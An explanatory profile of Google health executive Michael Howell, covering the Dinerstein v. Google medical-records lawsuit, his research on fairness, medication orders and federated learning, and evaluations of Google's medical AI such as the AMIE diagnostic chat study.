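Google and the university replied that the law allowed what they had done. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a hospital treat records as anonymous if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including all dates more exact than the year, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small. It also lets a hospital share a "limited data set" for research, which may include dates but not names, phone numbers or record numbers, if the recipient agrees not to identify anyone. The university could also point to its admission form, in which patients agreed that their records could be used for research if an ethics board approved it and the risk was minimal. Under the form, they would not be paid for any resulting product. Ethics boards had approved the study, and UChicago Medicine had said Google kept the records separate from its consumer data.

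Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the case on 4 September 2020, but Dinerstein won several of the arguments. Pallmeyer found that the data agreement appeared to meet the rules for a limited data set. However, the hospital had promised in its privacy notice to get written permission before selling a patient's information. The university argued that a sale means a payment of money, and Google described the deal as an exchange of research. Pallmeyer pointed out that HIPAA's definition of a sale covers anything of value received in return, even indirectly, and the university's perpetual licence appeared to qualify. Dinerstein had therefore plausibly alleged that the hospital had broken its promise.

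He lost because he could not show that the breach had caused him financial loss. He argued that he had overpaid for care that was supposed to include privacy, and that Google or the hospital owed him a royalty. Pallmeyer rejected the first argument as too vague and the second because he had no recognised property right in his medical information. She also declined to create a right to sue over breaches of medical confidentiality, which Illinois courts had not recognised. Her view of the sale was provisional, since a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true.

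Dinerstein appealed, and on 11 July 2023 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that he lacked standing to sue. To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), the risk that someone might identify him in future was not enough, especially as he had not alleged that Google had taken any step to identify him. The judges also held that a broken contract is not by itself a concrete injury, a question Pallmeyer had called close and decided the other way.

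Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), a law firm's commentary, described the decision as a major win for privacy compliance officers. The defendants won on standing, and according to the docket entry on PacerMonitor (2023), the judges changed Pallmeyer's judgment into a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. The court therefore had no power to rule on the merits, and the case ended without a decision on whether the sharing was proper, whether the hospital had sold its patients' information, or whether Google could have identified them. Garmisa, writing in the *Chicago Daily Law Bulletin*, reported that federal judges in New York and Washington, D.C. had since rejected the decision's reasoning on contracts.

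Howell was not a defendant, and Pallmeyer's opinion does not mention him. He helped lead the collaboration and publicly supported using the notes, but that does not show who decided to leave the dates in or how the hospital cleaned the text.

### A team of one at Google Research

Howell left Chicago for Google in October 2017, nearly two years before the lawsuit. He started as chief clinical strategist at Google Research and worked with Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, on uses of machine learning in health care. He became chief clinical officer in 2020, though short accounts of his career sometimes say he joined Google Health with that title.

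Howell told Osmosis that he joined Google as a "singleton", with no staff, and that the company placed him in its research group because that group was doing more health care work than any other part of Google in North America. When he did not understand something about machine learning, he could usually find the person who had invented it. One example he gave was an embedding space, in which a model represents words or other items as points, with similar items close together. The explanation was useful to a doctor who had spent years unable to use clinical notes, because embeddings are one of the main ways of turning text into numbers.

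### Fairness and medication orders

One of Howell's first papers at Google was *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018), written with Alvin Rajkomar, Marshall Chin and others. It dealt with a risk in the method he had come to work on, which is that a model trained on past records learns how hospitals treated people, including any group they treated badly. The paper gave an example from criminal justice. Among defendants who did not reoffend, a model for predicting crime had labelled black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants.

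The abstract on Howell's Google Research profile lists four requirements for a fair system. The system should be equally accurate for disadvantaged groups, allocate resources to them in proportion to need, improve outcomes for all patients, and protect patients' privacy and trust during development and testing.

A model can fail the test of equal accuracy while its overall results look good. Suppose 100 patients die, 90 from a large group and 10 from a small one, and the model had flagged 81 of the first group and five of the second. It caught 86% of deaths overall but missed half of those in the small group. An accurate model can also fail to allocate help by need. If a group has had trouble getting care, its members' records will contain few visits and treatments, and a model that predicts future use of care may correctly predict that they will use little. Giving them less help on that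 basis would be unfair.

The requirements can also conflict. To check whether a model works for a small group, researchers need records that show who belongs to it, but the smaller the group, the easier it is to identify someone in it. Dinerstein had argued that many of the Chicago hospital's patients were poor and less able than others to defend their privacy. A model could easily serve those same patients badly if researchers left their records out.

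In 2020 Howell and colleagues published *Predicting inpatient medication orders from electronic health record data*. They used more than three million drug orders from one academic medical centre to train two models, a logistic regression and a deep learning model that processed the record as a sequence. Each time a doctor was about to place an order, the models ranked 990 possible drugs.

| | Deep learning | Logistic regression |
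| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered drugs that were in the model's top 10 | 55% | 49% |
| Ordered drugs that were in the model's top 25 | 75% | 69% |

This comparison is fairer than the main one in the 2018 paper, because the baseline was a model trained on the same centre's orders rather than a short clinical score. The deep learning model did better by six percentage points on both measures, a real but modest gain. The team also reported that 93% of the deep learning model's top-10 lists included at least one drug that doctors ordered within the next day. That is a much easier test, since a hospital patient may get many drugs in a day and only one has to match.

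The study measured agreement with doctors, not whether the orders were right. That measure is useful if the aim is to save doctors time or to spot an order that looks like a mistake. Howell's work in Boston shows its limits. If doctors prescribe acid suppressants out of habit to patients who do not need them, a model trained on their orders will learn to suggest the same drugs and will score better for doing so.

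## Chief clinical officer, then chief health officer

In 2020 Howell became Google's chief clinical officer and deputy chief health officer, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 Google Health leaders to know*. He reported to Karen DeSalvo, who had joined in 2019 as the company's first chief health officer after running health technology policy in the Obama administration.

Google broke up its health division in 2021 and spread the units across the company, which left Howell's clinicians working on products that other parts of the company ran. DeSalvo presented this as a strength in Axios' *Google exec lays out dispersed health strategy* (2024), saying that Google had made health part of all its product areas.

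Becker's Hospital Review's *Google's health chief retiring* reported that DeSalvo announced her retirement on 2 May 2025 and said she was handing "the baton" to Howell. Her last day was 1 August. A Google spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company would keep its clinical team but not look for a new chief clinical officer. Howell introduced The Check Up, Google's annual health event, in New York on 17 March 2026. The World Health Summit's *Michael Howell* page still listed him as chief health officer for a workshop on the integrity of health information in October 2026.

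### Doctors inside a technology company

Howell's doctors and nurses worked alongside the engineers on Search, YouTube and Med-PaLM, a language model that Google had tuned for medicine. In STAT's *How doctors and nurses shape Google’s AI, DEA extends telehealth flexibilities*, he argued that asking a doctor for advice only at the start and end of a project is too little, because a product "is made by a thousand little decisions along the way". He said he also had to know the technical and business constraints, since "random advice about pulmonology" would not help anyone.

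Suppose engineers are deciding how much of an answer about chest pain to show on a phone before the reader has to tap for more. That design decision determines whether the reader sees the advice to call an ambulance. A doctor who checks only the finished text could approve every word without noticing that the advice might be hidden.

Google's job advertisement for a *Senior Clinical Specialist, AI Evaluations* describes another part of the work. The clinician develops ways to evaluate how AI models perform on health tasks and uses medical evidence to influence the products.

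Howell co-authored *Building a Clinical Team in a Large Technology Company* (DeSalvo, 2023), which proposed that technology companies build strong clinical teams that already know the health system. The paper offered this as an alternative to the two usual arguments, that technology companies must disrupt health care or that they will fail because they will never understand it. It drew on several years of building Google's team and adapting it during Covid-19, and warned that hiring clinicians meant a cultural change for the company.

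The argument is plausible. In Boston, people who knew intensive care well had misjudged why antibiotics were late, and engineers with no hospital experience would probably do worse. But DeSalvo and Howell were describing a team they ran, and a clinician who spots a problem may not have the power to delay a launch. That power matters more when the product belongs to another part of the company.

Howell also kept publishing research, co-writing *Privacy-first Health Research with Federated Learning* (2021). In federated learning, each hospital or phone trains a model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. The team also used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. According to the abstract on his Google Research profile, these models were about as accurate as models trained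 on pooled data. If Google and the Chicago hospital had worked this way, the records behind the lawsuit could have stayed at the hospital.

### Three epochs of AI

In *Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2024, Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo set out a scheme for health care leaders who had to decide what AI to buy and how to judge its risks. The article's premise was that grouping all AI together is like grouping bacterial and viral infections together, which can lead a doctor to the wrong treatment.

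The table applies the scheme to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Classifiers that read photographs for the disease exist, and Google researchers reported that theirs matched ophthalmologists. The other two uses in the table are illustrative examples.

| Epoch | How it works | Use in diabetic eye disease | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI 1.0, from the 1950s | People write if-then rules or build probabilistic models | Send a reminder if a patient has had no eye examination for a year | The rules contain a mistake or do not fit the patient |
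| AI 2.0, from the early 2010s | A deep learning model learns one task from labelled examples | Classify a photograph of the retina as healthy or diseased | The photograph differs from those in the training data |
| AI 3.0, from about 2022 | A generative model does many tasks on instruction, without retraining | Write one letter to a specialist and another to the patient's mother | The letter reports a finding that is not in the record |

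The last failure is a hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. Howell and his co-authors attributed hallucinations and poor arithmetic to the way engineers train language models. Engineers have a model predict each next word in a huge collection of documents and adjust it when the prediction is wrong. When someone asks a basic model for a journal reference, it produces likely words without looking anything up. The arithmetic example is now dated because the leading models are very good at mathematics, but invented facts are still a problem.

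The scheme is useful because a hospital has to test these tools differently. It can test a retinal classifier by asking specialists to label 1,000 photographs and counting the model's mistakes. A letter has no single right answer, and a model that writes good letters may still write bad discharge instructions.

The boundaries between the epochs are less clear than they appear in the table. Logistic regression belongs to AI 1.0 in this scheme, yet it learns from labelled outcomes much as deep learning does. Many hospitals also still use older methods such as if-then rules. More importantly, the scheme leaves out AI that acts, for example by ordering a test or filing an insurance claim. The three epochs are mostly about what a model predicts or writes, but a model that can act may do the wrong thing before anyone has read its output.

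Howell (2024) took the history further back in lecture slides from July of that year, titled *the history of artificial intelligence … and diagnosis?*. They include a 1982 test of INTERNIST-I, a program built from expert knowledge of diseases. On 19 published cases, the program did about as well as the hospital's clinicians but worse than the experts who discussed the cases in print. Its evaluators still judged it too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it could not explain its reasoning.

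### Machine-written medical summaries

Summarising patient records is an obvious use for generative AI, because few doctors have time to read hundreds of pages before an appointment. But it is easy to get dangerously wrong. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it, and a doctor who trusts the summary has no reason to check the full record.

Howell co-authored *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI* in *Nature Medicine* (2024). According to the abstract, the paper uses MedLM, a Google medical model, as its example. It proposes using existing safety standards and guidance, and developing new methods for risks specific to language models.

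Safety standards for medical devices generally require a manufacturer to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the worst risks, and keep monitoring after release. Much of this also applies to a language model that summarises patient records. The missing allergy, for instance, is a hazard, and one way to control it is to copy allergies straight from the record instead of having the model write them. Estimating the likelihood is harder, because a language model may summarise the same record differently each time and may fail on a type of note that nobody thought to test.

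### What Howell predicted in 2023

Howell spoke publicly about AI as a Google executive, and he disclosed in his 2024 slides that he owned equity in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Even so, some of his statements were more cautious than a sales pitch.

He told Osmosis in August 2023 that Google's model had correctly answered about 67% of a set of licensing-exam questions in December 2022 and about 85% by May 2023. About 60% was considered a pass. He then said that no one would let a medical student practise alone after passing the exams. One sample question in his slides shows why. It describes a pregnant woman who takes carbamazepine, a seizure drug, and the test-taker must choose which of four complications her child is most at risk of. A real patient might not mention the drug, and her doctor would have no list of complications to choose from.

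Howell was more interested in a second test, in which the model and a group of physicians answered real health questions from Google Search and other physicians compared the answers. By May 2023, the reviewers strongly preferred the model's answers on eight of nine measures. This test was closer to how people use the technology, but the reviewers judged only the text of the answers, not whether people who read them made better decisions.

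His main forecast was that health care organisations would first use generative AI away from the bedside, to search records and do administrative work, and later extend it to clinical care. He did not consider administrative work trivial, and cited the Boston printer as proof. In a JAMA interview the next month, he said AI might later help doctors avoid missed or late diagnoses because it does not get tired, according to *Google Health’s chief clinical officer envisions AI as a vital support tool* in Becker's Hospital Review.

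Howell also predicted that AI would not replace doctors but that "doctors who use AI are going to replace doctors who don't". He compared doctors with accountants, who kept their profession when spreadsheets replaced paper ledgers. The prediction is hard to test because he gave no date and said he did not know how the work would change. If nearly every doctor ends up using AI, it will come true in a sense, but a medical student could learn little from that about how many doctors hospitals will need.

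In the same interview he said that the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came out about six months after he joined Google in October 2017. It actually came out in June 2017.

### Administrative uses first?

Google's products in 2026 fit the main forecast fairly well. On 10 November Google Cloud launched Gemini for healthcare, which connects to a hospital's or insurer's systems to find patient records, prepare paperwork and check insurance details. Hughes reported that it was available only in preview (*Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, 2026). John D'Angelo, chief executive of the New York health system Northwell, said that scattered records lead to repeat scans and wasted spending (Gioino, *Google launches Gemini for healthcare*, 2026). Better access to records could plausibly reduce both, but a product still in preview is too new to have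 shown savings.

Other companies began with similar tasks. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) described an Amazon product that handles patient identity checks and appointments. The product helped one health system move 630 hours of staff time a week from identity checks to helping patients directly.

The forecast applied only to generative AI, because deep learning had already reached clinical work. In a Mayo Clinic study that AHA cites, a model developed with Google outlined areas on scans for radiotherapy of head and neck cancers. Its outlines needed little or no revision 90% of the time, compared with 53% for outlines drawn by hand, and the process took 76% less time.

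Generative AI was also moving towards clinical care, under close supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system at Beth Israel Deaconess, Howell's old hospital. Howell was not an author. AMIE interviewed patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice might cause harm.

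The March preprint covered 100 patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), published days after the study appeared in *The Lancet*, puts the number at 98, while AHA's account of an interview with Howell puts it at 120. The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they corrected or supplemented as many as six chats.

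No chats were stopped, which is encouraging but weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If three chats in every 100 needed stopping, a study of 98 patients would still have about a one in 20 chance of including none. The patients were also at lower risk than average. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem. Participants also needed to speak English as their main language and to use a computer.

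In the preprint, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Independent clinicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, found no significant difference between AMIE and the patients' own clinicians in the overall quality of diagnoses or the safety of treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the patients' own clinicians could examine them, which AMIE could not, and had also received AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If they followed those suggestions, their diagnoses would agree with AMIE's more often for that reason alone.

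Google announced the *Lancet* publication in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study gives little support to that claim because it had no comparison group, though patients reported high satisfaction and clinicians said the summaries helped them prepare. In February 2026 Google announced plans for a stronger test, a nationwide randomised trial of conversational AI with Included Health, a telemedicine company. According to AHA, Howell told Modern Healthcare that Google wanted to "build the evidence base for where AI works, and where it doesn't".

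### Health answers without a doctor

The forecast that administrative uses would come first was about health care organisations. The public could use chatbots without waiting for those organisations to adopt them, and many people were soon asking about their symptoms with no clinician involved.

Howell had long wanted to give the public better medical information. He told Osmosis about a critically ill man whose wife, a second-grade teacher, correctly named his very rare disease, microscopic polyangiitis. She had typed what the doctors said into Google, and the disease appeared in seven of the top ten results. Howell felt he was "seeing the future", though he acknowledged that most searches do not go so well. A person who reads one confident AI answer has less chance of noticing an error than the teacher, who had ten results to compare.

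Such mistakes were common in 2026. Houston (2026) reported in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that, in one test, a fifth of the answers from five chatbots, including Google's Gemini, were "highly problematic". The figure combines all five, so Gemini may have done better or worse. In TechRadar's *‘It is full of incorrect nutrition facts’*, Fitbit users complained that Google Health's food tracking gave them false information, but their complaints do not show how often the errors happen.

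Google's own research also found problems. Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, reported on a *Nature* study in which a Google health agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks but left safety gaps in 17% of summaries. The agent appears to be the research system described in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper Howell did not co-write. The system divides a question among three specialist models. If a user asks how to sleep better, one model analyses data from the user's watch, another supplies medical knowledge, and a third acts as a coach. A 17% rate is high for advice that no clinician checks, but the danger depends on whether the typical gap is a missing reminder to see a doctor or advice that could injure someone.

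Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argued that nobody outside the companies can measure the resulting harm. If an AI answer persuades someone to ignore chest pain, no record of the answer exists outside the platform, and the person has nowhere to report it. Howell could study unexpected deaths in Boston because the hospital counted them, but public health authorities have no comparable count for AI answers. Menczer recommended measures ranging from voluntary transparency by the platforms to regulation. Google could adopt the voluntary ones without waiting for a law, and Howell, as its chief health officer, is well placed to argue for them.
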